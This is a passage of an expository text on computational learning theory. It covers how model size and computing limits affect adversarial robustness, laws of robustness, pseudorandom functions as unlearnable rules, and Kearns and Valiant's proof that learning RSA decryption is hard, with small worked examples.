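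The proof must cover every short model. As with P, it is enough to consider a truly random Q, much of which remains uncertain given a short model. Garg and colleagues then apply a lemma of Dodis and Smith on adding two strings, which requires one string to have nearly full min-entropy and every parity of the other's bits to be nearly balanced between 0 and 1. Here the first string is the mask and the second is the noisy codeword. An intact codeword fails the second condition because some parities of its bits always equal 0. But each of these parities involves more than 64 symbols, so the probability that none of the 32 random symbols is among them is at most (3/4)^32, about 1 in 10,000. If the mask's min-entropy is t bits below the maximum, the masked noisy codeword is within 2^(t/2 − 1)/10,000 of uniformly random. For t = 20 this is about 5%, so the altered input contains almost no information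 about the message. For t ≥ 29, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

The lemma therefore tolerates a loss of about a tenth of a bit per symbol, however long the symbols are. Reed–Solomon symbols need at least log₂ n bits, because the polynomial needs n different points, so the tolerated fraction of Q shrinks like 1/log λ as λ grows. This is why the formal theorem rules out robust error below 1/3 only for efficient learners whose models have at most c·β/log λ bits, whereas the paper's informal summary gives a requirement proportional to β. The logarithm makes little difference when β = λ^10.

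The attack in the proof would fail against some models shorter than Q. A model that stored half of the mask could unmask 128 codeword symbols, about 16 of them wrong, and a decoder can recover the message from these symbols if at most 32 are wrong. An attacker who targeted the stored half could do more damage, but the theorem does not cover such an attack.

### When the attacker has to forge a signature

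The attack on the masked message takes very little computation. Garg and colleagues also built a task on which an attacker's success depends on its computing time. The task uses a *digital signature scheme*, in which a signer generates a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The scheme is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm, given the public key and a valid signature on one message, can produce a valid signature on a different message, except with negligible probability. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions do.

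The label of each input is a random bit b. For every input, the source generates a new pair of keys. The input contains:

- the public key;
- the bit b together with a signature on it;
- a random string v and the bit b + ⟨v, S⟩, where S is a truly random string of α bits that stays the same for every input.

Each part is encoded, and the codes protecting the key, v and the last bit withstand any attack within the budget. The code protecting the signed bit is weaker. Suppose it encodes messages of k = 64 symbols as codewords of n = 1,024 symbols. An ordinary decoder can correct up to 480 errors, but the attacker may change 768 symbols. The model therefore uses *list decoding*, which returns every message whose codeword differs from the received string in at most a given number of places. For Reed–Solomon codes, a fast algorithm by Guruswami and Sudan can do this for up to (1 − √(k/n))·n places,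 which is 768 here.

A fixed program solves the task against a polynomial-time attacker. It decodes the public key, lists the candidate pairs of a bit and a signature, and outputs the bit whose signature is valid. The true pair is always on the list, so the program can go wrong only if the list also contains a valid signature on the opposite bit. An attacker who could quickly make this happen could be combined with the list decoder to forge signatures quickly. Collecting other inputs does not help the attacker, because every input has its own keys. The program does not depend on data, so the learner needs no examples and its model has no parameters.

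An unbounded attacker can do the following.

1. Decode b.
2. Search through all possible signatures until one passes the public check for the opposite bit, 1 − b.
3. Encode 1 − b with the forged signature, and copy 512 randomly chosen symbols of this codeword over the original one.

The result is half one codeword and half the other, and it looks the same whether b is 0 or 1. The list now contains two valid pairs, so b can be determined only from b + ⟨v, S⟩. By the entropy argument, a model of at most α/2 bits leaves ⟨v, S⟩ almost perfectly random. Every learner with models this short, even an unbounded one, therefore has robust error above 1/3. A learner can find all α bits of S from intact examples by solving linear equations, and a model that stores them still answers correctly.

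The polynomial-time attacker can read b, encode a pair and overwrite 512 symbols, and the only step it cannot carry out is forging. On this task, limiting the attacker's time reduces the necessary model size from more than α/2 bits to zero.

### Earlier work on computation and adversarial examples

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) began the search for a computational explanation of adversarial examples in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Against the second reason, they proved that if robust classifiers exist, an unbounded learner can find one from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate classifiers, as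 in the finite-class bound. In support of the third, they constructed a task that is easy to learn without robustness, and for which only a few examples are needed to determine a robust classifier. But any algorithm that sees only approximate averages over the data, instead of single examples, needs exponentially many averages to learn a robust classifier for this task.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces that restriction on the algorithm with a cryptographic assumption. The task is to tell random strings from the outputs of a generator with a trapdoor. Anyone who knows the factors of a certain large number can distinguish the two quickly. An extra bit in each input reveals the label, so the task is easy until an attacker overwrites that bit.

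In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan observed that the efficient classifier in this construction tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, because it has to search all the places where the changes could be. Using error-correcting codes, and assuming only that one-way functions exist, they constructed a task on which an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a classifier that does better than chance under attack.

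They also proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient learner can find one, the task yields a one-way function. They would be surprised if classifying ordinary images produced cryptography, so they suggested that when natural tasks have robust classifiers, fast algorithms for finding them probably exist too. This argument is suggestive at most, because the converse uses a strong definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attack must defeat every efficient learner.

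These papers limit the learner's running time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker's instead. It takes any classification problem with a vulnerable classifier, attaches a signature to each input, and lets the classifier refuse to answer when the signature is invalid. Polynomial-time attackers then gain almost nothing, while unbounded attackers succeed about as often as before. The idea of using new keys for each input comes from this paper. With one fixed key pair, the learner would have to receive the public key separately from the examples, and only the holder of the secret key could generate data. The paper also proves that such a gap between the two kinds of attacker can exist only if some problems in NP are hard on average.

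*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proved that every efficiently learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders whose computing resources are roughly the square root of the attacker's, or a defence that holds against all attackers weaker than the defender by the same margin.

### A price of robustness that does not depend on computing time

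Robustness can also require large models for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by a model's *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, with a mean squared error at least ε below the noise level σ². With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

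(ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

A model whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the problem grows therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are generally enough to fit the examples without that bound.

The argument uses *isoperimetry*, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres. When data in d dimensions has this property, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs noticeably from its average with probability only about e^(−d/L²). Suppose the labels are random signs. A fixed function with this Lipschitz constant cannot be near +1 on a sizeable part of the data and near −1 on another, so for at least one of the two labels, it fits each example with that label with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). About half the examples have that label, so the function fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring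 constants in the exponent. A class must then contain about e^(nd/L²) functions before one of them is likely to fit. Since p parameters of limited precision give about e^p functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, p must be at least about nd/L², up to the same factor.

This count of functions does not depend on running time, so the law also applies to unbounded learners. Efficient learners need no more parameters than unbounded ones, because a model can store the n examples, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each one. The bumps do not overlap because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart.

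The law also assumes noisy labels. The cryptographic tasks have no label noise, which is why an unbounded learner can be robust on the masked message with only two seeds. The law bounds the number of parameters needed to memorise noise smoothly, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that a learner could avoid needing that many by stopping its training at the noise level. Compressing a large trained network into a smaller one does not avoid the requirement, unless the large network is exponentially large.

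Most of the later work concerns two other assumptions. One is that the parameters are of at most polynomial size. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this assumption is necessary for networks with three layers. For two layers, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without it, up to one logarithmic factor, for all continuous piecewise-linear activations. Each neuron puts creases into the function, and creases along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a crease where its slope changes by more than 2L, so the Lipschitz bound keeps the effective weights small.

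The factor d depends on the other assumption, isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary data in a bounded region, but its bound is of order √(n/p), with no d. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers the full bound for data with heavier, exponential tails, provided that the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that limit, the result guarantees only that a smooth model needs about n√d parameters, instead of nd, and for some distributions the full bound does fail there. This matters in high dimensions, where nd parameters is far more than 61 per example.

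The number of parameters needed also depends on how many bits each one can hold. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) reports that networks with ReLU activations can memorise N examples with only about √N parameters. Since the labels can contain N bits, each parameter must then hold about √N bits. The same number of parameters is enough for robust memorisation when the protected region around each example is small compared with the distance between differently labelled examples, but more are needed as the region grows.

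Experiments agree with the law only loosely. Bubeck and Sellke compared it with earlier results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the images have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, the law predicts one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative, since the effective dimension and the noise level are guesses.

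In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, whereas the law concerns the worst possible change. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) is closer to the law, and found that networks with higher accuracy under attack also had lower estimated Lipschitz constants. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that studies of image classifiers had concluded that scale alone does not solve the problem, and that evidence on whether scale helps or hurts language models was mixed.

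## Pseudorandom functions: rules that no efficient learner can learn at any size

An efficient learner can learn the pseudorandom inner product, with or without an attacker, once its model is large enough. For some other short and fast rules, no model size is enough. Valiant pointed to such rules in 1984. Besides his argument from ciphers, he cited a new result, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali set out in *How to construct random functions*. The result implied that if factoring integers is intractable, no efficient learner can learn the class of all Boolean circuits, even if it can choose inputs and ask for their labels. An unbounded learner needs only polynomially many examples, so lack of data is not the obstacle.

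The result concerns *pseudorandom functions*. A family of them has one function F_s for each λ-bit key s, and anyone who holds the key can compute F_s(x) quickly. To define security, imagine a sealed box that contains either F_s, for a random key s, or a truly random function R, which gives every input its own independent random output. An observer A may put inputs to the box, choosing each one after seeing the earlier outputs, and then outputs 0 or 1. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient A,

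|Pr[A = 1 when the box holds F_s] − Pr[A = 1 when the box holds R]|

is negligible. Goldreich and colleagues quoted Alan Turing, who had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that answered one sixteen-digit number with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones.

A pseudorandom generator does not directly provide a pseudorandom function. A rule on 128-bit inputs needs 2^128 labels. One could define the label of x as the x-th output bit of a generator that adds one bit per round, but reaching a bit in the middle would take 2^127 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues found a way to compute any label in 128 steps.

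### A tree of pseudorandom strings

Let G be a generator that doubles the length of its seed, and let G₀(v) and G₁(v) be the left and right halves of G(v). Put the key s at the root of a binary tree. A node that holds the string v has two children, which hold G₀(v) and G₁(v). The bits of the input choose the path from the root, 0 for left and 1 for right, and the output is the string at the end of the path:

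F_s(x₁x₂…x_k) = G_{x_k}(… G_{x₂}(G_{x₁}(s)) …).

For a yes-or-no label, one can take the last bit of that string. Here is a toy generator with two-bit seeds.

| v | G₀(v) | G₁(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 01 | 10 |

With the key 10 and the input 010, the first input bit is 0, so the path goes to the left half of G(10), which is 01. The second bit is 1, so the path goes to the right half of G(01), which is 00. The third bit is 0, so the path goes to the left half of G(00), which is 10. The output is 10 and the label is 0. The leaves for inputs 000 to 111 are, in order, 01, 10, 10, 01, 11, 00, 01 and 11.

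With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2^128 leaves, far too many to store, but making a prediction requires computing only the 128 strings on one path. A 128-bit key specifies the whole rule.

The leaves look random because one can replace the tree's strings with truly random ones, level by level. The two strings below the root are the output of G on a random seed, so no efficient observer can tell them from two random strings. The random replacements then serve as seeds, so the same step works for the four strings below them, and so on down to the leaves. Lower levels contain too many strings to replace them all, but q questions involve at most q paths, so at most q runs of G matter on each level. If no efficient test distinguishes one run of G from random with an advantage above ε, the observer's advantage is at most kqε, as Bogdanov and Rosen show in their survey *Pseudorandom Functions*.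 For k = 128, a million questions and ε = 2^(−100), this is about 2^(−73).

Pseudorandom generators can be built from one-way functions, and pseudorandom functions can be built from those generators. Conversely, if pseudorandom functions exist, so do one-way functions, because an observer who could recover the key s from the outputs of F_s could easily tell F_s from a random function.

### Why every efficient learner fails

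Suppose an efficient learner predicts the labels of F_s, for a random key s, with accuracy 1/2 + γ on uniformly random inputs. Then the test from the inner-product proof can find out what the sealed box contains. The box now supplies the labels, both for random examples and for any inputs the learner asks about. The test then draws one more random input x and outputs 1 if the learner's model and the box give x the same label.

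If the box holds F_s, the output is 1 with probability 1/2 + γ. If the box holds a random function, the label of x is a fair coin toss unrelated to anything the learner has seen, unless x is one of the t inputs whose labels it already received, which has probability at most t/2^k. The test's advantage is therefore at least γ − t/2^k. That advantage must be negligible, and t/2^k is negligible for long inputs, so γ is negligible too.

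The proof for the inner product needed a second step, which showed that a short model leaves too much of a random string undetermined. This proof doesn't need that step, because a random function's unseen labels don't depend on the labels the learner has seen. The learner can't predict them better than by guessing, however long its model is.

Valiant's definition requires a learner to succeed on every distribution of inputs, but efficient learners of pseudorandom functions fail even on the uniform distribution. Letting the learner choose inputs and see their outputs does not help, because the definition of a pseudorandom function already lets the observer do this. If the learner receives only random examples, learning is hard even for what Bogdanov and Rosen call a *weak* pseudorandom function, which has to look random only on random inputs.

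The learner also fails on almost every key. If it reached 90% accuracy on one key in a thousand, one could check each model on fresh examples and toss a coin instead whenever the model was no better than chance. The average accuracy over all keys would then be at least about 50.04%, which is enough for the test to work.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Kearns and Valiant, states that if a one-way function exists, then for some polynomial p, no polynomial-time learner can learn the circuits with at most p(n) gates. This includes improper learners, which may output any kind of fast-running model.

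### Why a larger model does not help

A learner can always store its examples in a table and guess on everything else. A million examples cover about one in 3 × 10^32 of the 128-bit inputs. Even a table of 10^24 labels would raise the accuracy above 50% by less than one part in 10^14. The unbounded learner's model has 128 bits, but an efficient learner cannot find an adequate model of any size it could write down.

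The inner product does not have this problem because it is linear. A learner that knows the labels of x and x′ can add them modulo 2 to get the label of the bitwise sum of x and x′ modulo 2. Once it has 16,384 linearly independent examples, every other input is a sum of inputs it has seen. In the tree, by contrast, the labels of 000 and 001 give an efficient learner no useful information about the label of 010.

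The same linearity makes the inner product easy to recognise. An algorithm can ask the box for the labels of two random inputs and of their sum, then check whether the third label is the sum of the first two. The inner product always passes, while a random function passes 20 such checks with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. The inner product is therefore not a pseudorandom function, although its coefficients P are pseudorandom.

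The length of the inputs also matters. With 20-bit inputs, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. After 4.8 million random examples, a learner has seen about 99% of them, and its table errs on about half a percent of inputs. The parameter gap is then between a 128-bit key and a table of about a million bits. If the number of leaves is a fixed power of λ, replacing the pseudorandom table with a random one, as in the proof for the inner product, shows that an efficient learner's model must be more than half as long as the table to keep its error below 10%. With 40-bit inputs, the table takes up 137 gigabytes, and with 128-bit inputs, no one could collect or store a useful part of it.

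Structure other than linearity can also help a learner. In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Blum added hints to the tree. An input in his class names a leaf and, for every left turn on the path to that leaf, also contains the string at the right-hand child. The label is the last bit of the string at the named leaf, and inputs of any other form have label 0. In the toy tree, the input for leaf 010 contains the string 11 from the right half of the tree and the string 01 from leaf 011. From this input, anyone can compute the strings at leaves 011 to 111, but not those at 000 or 001.

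A learner that sees m random examples can keep the leftmost positive example and compute everything to its right, which on average covers about m/(m + 1) of the distribution. It therefore learns quickly, with a model about as long as one input. But if an adversary presents the leaves from right to left and asks for a prediction each time, an efficient learner errs on nearly half of them. An unbounded learner can learn in either order.

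### Shallower circuits

The tree applies G 128 times in a row, so its circuits are deep and its unlearnability does not carry over to classes of shallow circuits. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold reduced the depth. One of their constructions, which Bogdanov and Rosen describe, uses a *synthesizer*, a function S that combines two strings into one. If a₁, …, a_q and b₁, …, b_q are random strings, all q² outputs S(a_i, b_j) must together look like independent random strings. The key contains two random strings for each input bit, and the bit selects one of them. S then combines the 128 selected strings in pairs, then the 64 results in pairs, and so on until one string remains, which takes seven rounds instead of 128.

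A second construction uses the powers of a number g in a setting where they repeat after a prime number q of steps. The key consists of random numbers a₀, a₁, …, a_k, none of them divisible by q, and the function is

F(x) = g^(a₀ · a₁^x₁ · a₂^x₂ ⋯ a_k^x_k).

This is again a walk down the tree. At position i, a 0 leaves the current value unchanged and a 1 raises it to the power a_i. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the exponent can be reduced modulo 11. With a₀ = 3, a₁ = 5, a₂ = 2, a₃ = 7 and the input 101, the exponent is 3 · 5 · 7 = 105, which reduces to 6, and the output is 2⁶ = 64, or 18 modulo 23. Since the steps combine into one product and one power, the circuit can be very shallow.

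Naor and Reingold (2004) proved in *Number Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo Random Functions* that this function is pseudorandom exactly when the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the triple (g^a, g^b, g^(ab)) from (g^a, g^b, g^c) for random a, b and c. They also gave a related function that is at least as hard to break as factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

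The Diffie–Hellman function can be computed with a constant number of layers of *threshold gates*, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Under that assumption, no efficient learner can learn polynomial-size circuits of this kind, even if it can ask for the outputs on inputs it chooses. Bogdanov and Rosen note that the same follows if learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo a number, is hard.

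For circuits of constant depth with only AND, OR and NOT gates, the obstacle is weaker. Michael Kharitonov proved in 1993 that learning them takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent of the running time grows like a power of log n, if factoring Blum integers is exponentially hard. The bound is only quasi-polynomial because these circuits can imitate a threshold gate only if it has few inputs, about a fixed power of log n, so they can compute a pseudorandom function only with a key of m = (log n)^c bits. If breaking such a key takes 2^(m^a) steps for some constant a > 0, this is more than polynomial once c is large enough, but trying all the keys takes only quasi-polynomial time.

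Nati Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan had already found an algorithm that learns these circuits on uniform inputs in quasi-polynomial time, so Kharitonov's bound is close to the best possible. Servedio lists further positive results for uniform inputs when the learner may ask questions, including a polynomial-time algorithm for DNF formulas and a quasi-polynomial one for constant-depth circuits that may also count their inputs modulo a fixed prime. By the sealed-box test, each of these algorithms is also an attack on any pseudorandom function in its class, so secure pseudorandom functions need circuits beyond these classes.

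Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, described it as a major open problem whether anything beyond the last of these classes has a learner better than brute force. They proved that for typical circuit classes, either polynomial-size circuits in the class can compute exponentially secure pseudorandom functions or a learner can beat brute force on those circuits, but not both. In this result, both the learner and the functions may use a separately designed circuit for each input length. They also showed how to turn a learner that beats brute force even slightly into one that runs in time about 2^(n^ε), for any ε > 0.

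### From hard learning to cryptography

A one-way function thus gives a learning problem that no efficient learner can solve. In *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993), Blum, Furst and colleagues proved a converse for a particular notion of a hard learning problem.

Hardness in Valiant's sense is too weak a basis for a cipher. It means only that every efficient learner fails on some rule and some distribution. A class can count as hard even if a learner succeeds on every rule when n is even and on all but a few scattered rules when n is odd. A cipher based on such a class would be nearly worthless.

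Blum and colleagues fix one distribution over the rules in the class and another over the inputs. Fast algorithms must be able to sample from both and compute every rule. A predictor receives polynomially many examples labelled by a random rule, then must guess the label of a new random input.

- The class is *weakly predictable on average* if some efficient predictor is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n), for some polynomial q.
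- The class is *strongly predictable on average* if, for every polynomial q, some efficient predictor is right with probability at least 1 − 1/q(n).

The probability is over the rule, the examples and the new input, and the predictor has to succeed only for infinitely many n, so a class is hard only if every efficient predictor fails for all large n. A class that is not strongly predictable gives a one-way function, and one that is not even weakly predictable also gives a pseudorandom generator and a secret-key cipher.

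The one-way function uses its random input to choose a rule f and inputs x₁, …, x_m, and it outputs

x₁, …, x_m, f(x₁), …, f(x_m).

Inverting this function means finding a rule in the class that agrees with m labelled examples. With polynomially many examples, such a rule almost always has error at most 1/q(n), by the same counting as in the finite-class bound. An inverter that succeeded with probability 1 − 1/q(n) would therefore predict new labels correctly with probability at least 1 − 3/q(n). No efficient learner can do this, so every efficient inverter fails with at least some noticeable probability. Evaluating many independent copies side by side gives a function that efficient algorithms can almost never invert.

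In the cipher, which is even simpler, the two parties share a rule f. To send a bit, the sender transmits a random input that f labels with that bit, and the receiver applies f to recover the bit. An eavesdropper who could read the bits could therefore predict f's labels better than chance.

Together, the converse and the tree imply that if efficient predictors cannot reach arbitrarily high accuracy on some class of this kind, then there is another class on which they cannot do better than random guessing, even when the inputs are uniform and they can choose their own questions.

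Blum and colleagues also proposed a concrete candidate, the parity rule with noise, in which each label is wrong with some fixed probability below 1/2. Gaussian elimination fails on such data because adding equations together also adds their errors. Assuming no efficient algorithm can recover the parity, they proved that a sample of inputs with noisy labels is pseudorandom.

### Sharper equivalences

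The 1993 learner knows the distributions of rules and inputs in advance, and the rule must be independent of the inputs. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, removed both restrictions. They proved that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient learner can cope with unknown distributions, and even with labels that no rule fits perfectly. The data must come from an efficient sampler with a secret of s bits, itself drawn at random by another efficient sampler. The learner then comes within ε of the best possible error from about s/ε² examples, which is optimal up to a constant factor. (The exact statement concerns functions that are one-way for infinitely many input lengths.)

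Its models have length of order n · s/ε², where n is the input length. For fixed ε, they are therefore longer than the secret by at most a factor of order n. On data of this kind, the gap between the secret and the efficient learner's model can be larger only if one-way functions exist.

Hirahara and Nanashima also showed that many learning tasks are equally hard on average. If efficient learners can do slightly better than chance on random circuits when inputs are uniform and they can ask questions, they can also learn from noisy random examples under unknown distributions. *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if learning to generate data, rather than label it, is hard on average. This holds whether or not the learner must output a generator from the known class. *Equivalence Between Average-Case Hardness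 of Learning and Cryptography for Mixed Quantum States* (2026) proves a counterpart for learning quantum states, where the matching cryptographic object may exist even if classical one-way functions do not.

The newest equivalence, from *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026), concerns model size. An algorithm sees labelled examples and must tell whether some fast program of length s predicts almost all the labels or no program up to σ times as long does noticeably better than chance. The difficulty depends on a number ℓ, roughly how many bits of outside help a sampler needs to produce one labelled example. If the labels are completely random, ℓ is 1, because the sampler can pick the input itself and needs help only with the label.

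They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this problem is hard on average for σ = Cℓ, where C is a constant. If the problem is hard for some larger factor, up to a fixed power of n, one-way functions also exist. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm could usually estimate the length of the shortest good model to within a factor of Cℓ.

For a slightly smaller factor, ℓ^(1−o(1)), the problem is hard on average if and only if NP contains problems that are hard on average. Theorists do not know whether the existence of such problems implies that one-way functions exist, and they call the hypothetical world with such problems but no one-way functions *Pessiland*. Closing the gap between the two factors would settle the question.

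## Predicting RSA decryption: the Kearns and Valiant theorem

If pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient learner can learn the class of all small circuits, but most rules that learning theorists study are much simpler. Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules that are still hard to learn and found them in public-key cryptography. Their paper, *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first appeared in 1989, and a journal version followed in 1994.

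In a public-key system, Alice publishes a program f that encrypts messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Anyone can send Alice a message x by computing y = f(x), and Eve, who intercepts y, cannot recover x. But Eve can encrypt any message x′ of her own with the public program and record the pair (f(x′), x′), which is a correct labelled example of decryption. She can make as many of these examples as time allows, whereas with a pseudorandom function only the holder of the key can label inputs. If an efficient learner could learn decryption from examples, Eve could run it and decrypt Alice's messages. In a secure system, therefore, no efficient learner can learn the decryption function, although Alice's own program computes it quickly. Kearns, in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, describes this as a duality between learning, where the goal is to infer future labels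 from past ones, and cryptography, where the goal is to find functions for which nobody can do this efficiently.

### Decrypting with N = 55

The best-known public-key system is RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978. Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N. In the version that Servedio works through, p and q are both 2 more than a multiple of 3. Anyone encrypts a number x by cubing it and keeping the remainder modulo N. Alice decrypts a ciphertext y by raising it to the power

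d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3

and again keeping the remainder.

Take p = 5 and q = 11, so that N = 55 and d = (2 · 4 · 10 + 1)/3 = 27. The message 7 becomes 7³ = 343, which is 13 modulo 55. To decrypt 13, Alice needs 13²⁷. Repeated squaring gives the powers whose exponents are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

13, 4, 16, 36, 31.

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the answer is 31 · 36 · 4 · 13, which is 7 modulo 55. Decryption works because 3 · 27 = 81 = 2 · 40 + 1, and every x that shares no factor with 55 satisfies x⁴⁰ = 1 modulo 55. Cubing x and raising the result to the power 27 therefore gives x⁸¹ = x modulo 55.

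Anyone who knows d can factor N. For example, d = 27 gives (p − 1)(q − 1) = (3 · 27 − 1)/2 = 40, so p + q = 55 + 1 − 40 = 16. The two numbers with sum 16 and product 55 are 5 and 11. Finding d is therefore as hard as factoring. But there could be a way to decrypt without d, so cryptographers make a stronger assumption than the hardness of factoring. They assume that no efficient algorithm can find x from N and a random ciphertext, except with negligible probability.

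### From whole messages to a single bit

Predicting a single bit of the message is a yes-or-no learning problem, and a 2,048-bit N gives 2,048 such problems. If an efficient learner could solve each of them with an error rate of at most one in 250,000, the 2,048 models together would recover a random message with probability above 99%. At least one of the bits must therefore be hard to predict this accurately. Kearns and Valiant proved a general version of this for any *trapdoor function*, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret.

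For RSA they proved the stronger result that the last bit of the message x, which is 1 if x is odd and 0 if x is even, is hard to predict even slightly better than by guessing. Eve can make the following examples for N = 55. A learner sees only the last two columns.

| Message x | Ciphertext x³ mod 55 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 17 | 0 |
| 9 | 14 | 1 |

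If a model predicts this label perfectly, Eve can use it to decrypt 13. Multiplying a ciphertext by 8 doubles the hidden message, because 8x³ = (2x)³. The new message is 2x if 2x is below 55, and 2x − 55 otherwise. The first is even and the second odd, so Eve learns from the new ciphertext's label whether x is below 27.5. Each further multiplication by 8 lets her halve the range of possible values of x.

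| Ciphertext | Predicted label | Range that remains for x |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 0 to 27.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 to 13.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.9 to 13.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 6.9 to 10.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| 17 | 0 | 6.9 to 7.7 |

The only whole number left is 7. For a 2,048-bit N, the search takes 2,048 predictions, so it works only if mistakes are very rare. With a model that is right 51% of the time, it would usually fail. But Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr proved in 1988 that combining such a model's answers on many related ciphertexts is enough to decrypt. Any efficient method that predicts the last bit with probability 1/2 + 1/r(n), for some polynomial r, gives an efficient method for decrypting RSA.

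To prove hardness, suppose that an efficient learner can achieve such an accuracy. An attacker who knows only N and the public exponent can run this learner, encrypting a random odd number whenever it needs an example with label 1 and a random even number whenever it needs one with label 0. These examples have exactly the distribution the learner requires, so it produces a model that predicts the last bit of a random message. By the 1988 theorem, this breaks RSA.

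Robert Schapire later proved that if an efficient learner can beat guessing by such a margin on every distribution, then some efficient learner can reach arbitrarily high accuracy on the same class. A small edge is therefore as hard to achieve as high accuracy in Valiant's model.

Kearns and Valiant include N and the public exponent in every input, so a single unlabeled input contains enough information to determine the decryption rule. An unbounded learner factors N and outputs the prime factor p as its model, which takes 1,024 bits when N has 2,048. An efficient learner gains nothing from more data, since it could generate the examples itself by encrypting random messages.

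### Putting the squares in the input

The decryption rule is still fairly complicated. For a 2,048-bit N, repeated squaring takes about 2,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and nobody knows a much shallower circuit for it. But Alice doesn't need the secret exponent d for the squaring, only for choosing which of the resulting powers to multiply together.

Kearns and Valiant therefore moved the squares into the input. Instead of the ciphertext 13, the learner receives the list 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. The rule multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers modulo 55 and outputs the last bit of the product. This rule is no easier to learn, because anyone can compute the list from the ciphertext by repeated squaring and then use a learner for the long inputs on the short ones.

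The new rule resembles a parity, except that it multiplies an unknown subset of the inputs modulo N instead of adding them modulo 2, and outputs only one bit of the result. Gaussian elimination finds the subset for a parity, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it for the new rule.

The trick makes the inputs longer. For a 2,048-bit N, the list has about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. This does not affect the theorem, because the length grows only as the square of the key length, but the hard rules have very long inputs relative to their security.

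The remaining step is to multiply many numbers together modulo N. Beame, Cook and Hoover showed in 1986 that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input AND and OR gates and NOT gates can compute such a product and its remainder modulo N. Their method computes the product modulo many small primes, using a table of logarithms to turn each product into a sum.

### Formulas, automata and threshold circuits

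A *Boolean formula* is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to at most one other gate. Any circuit can be unfolded into a formula by copying its shared parts. A circuit of depth k becomes a formula with at most 2^k leaves, which is the polynomial n^c when k = c · log₂ n. The decryption rule is therefore a formula of polynomial size, and no efficient learner can learn the class of such formulas. The result holds even for formulas without negations in which each variable appears only once, because the input bits and their negations can be repeated so that every occurrence of a variable has its own copy.

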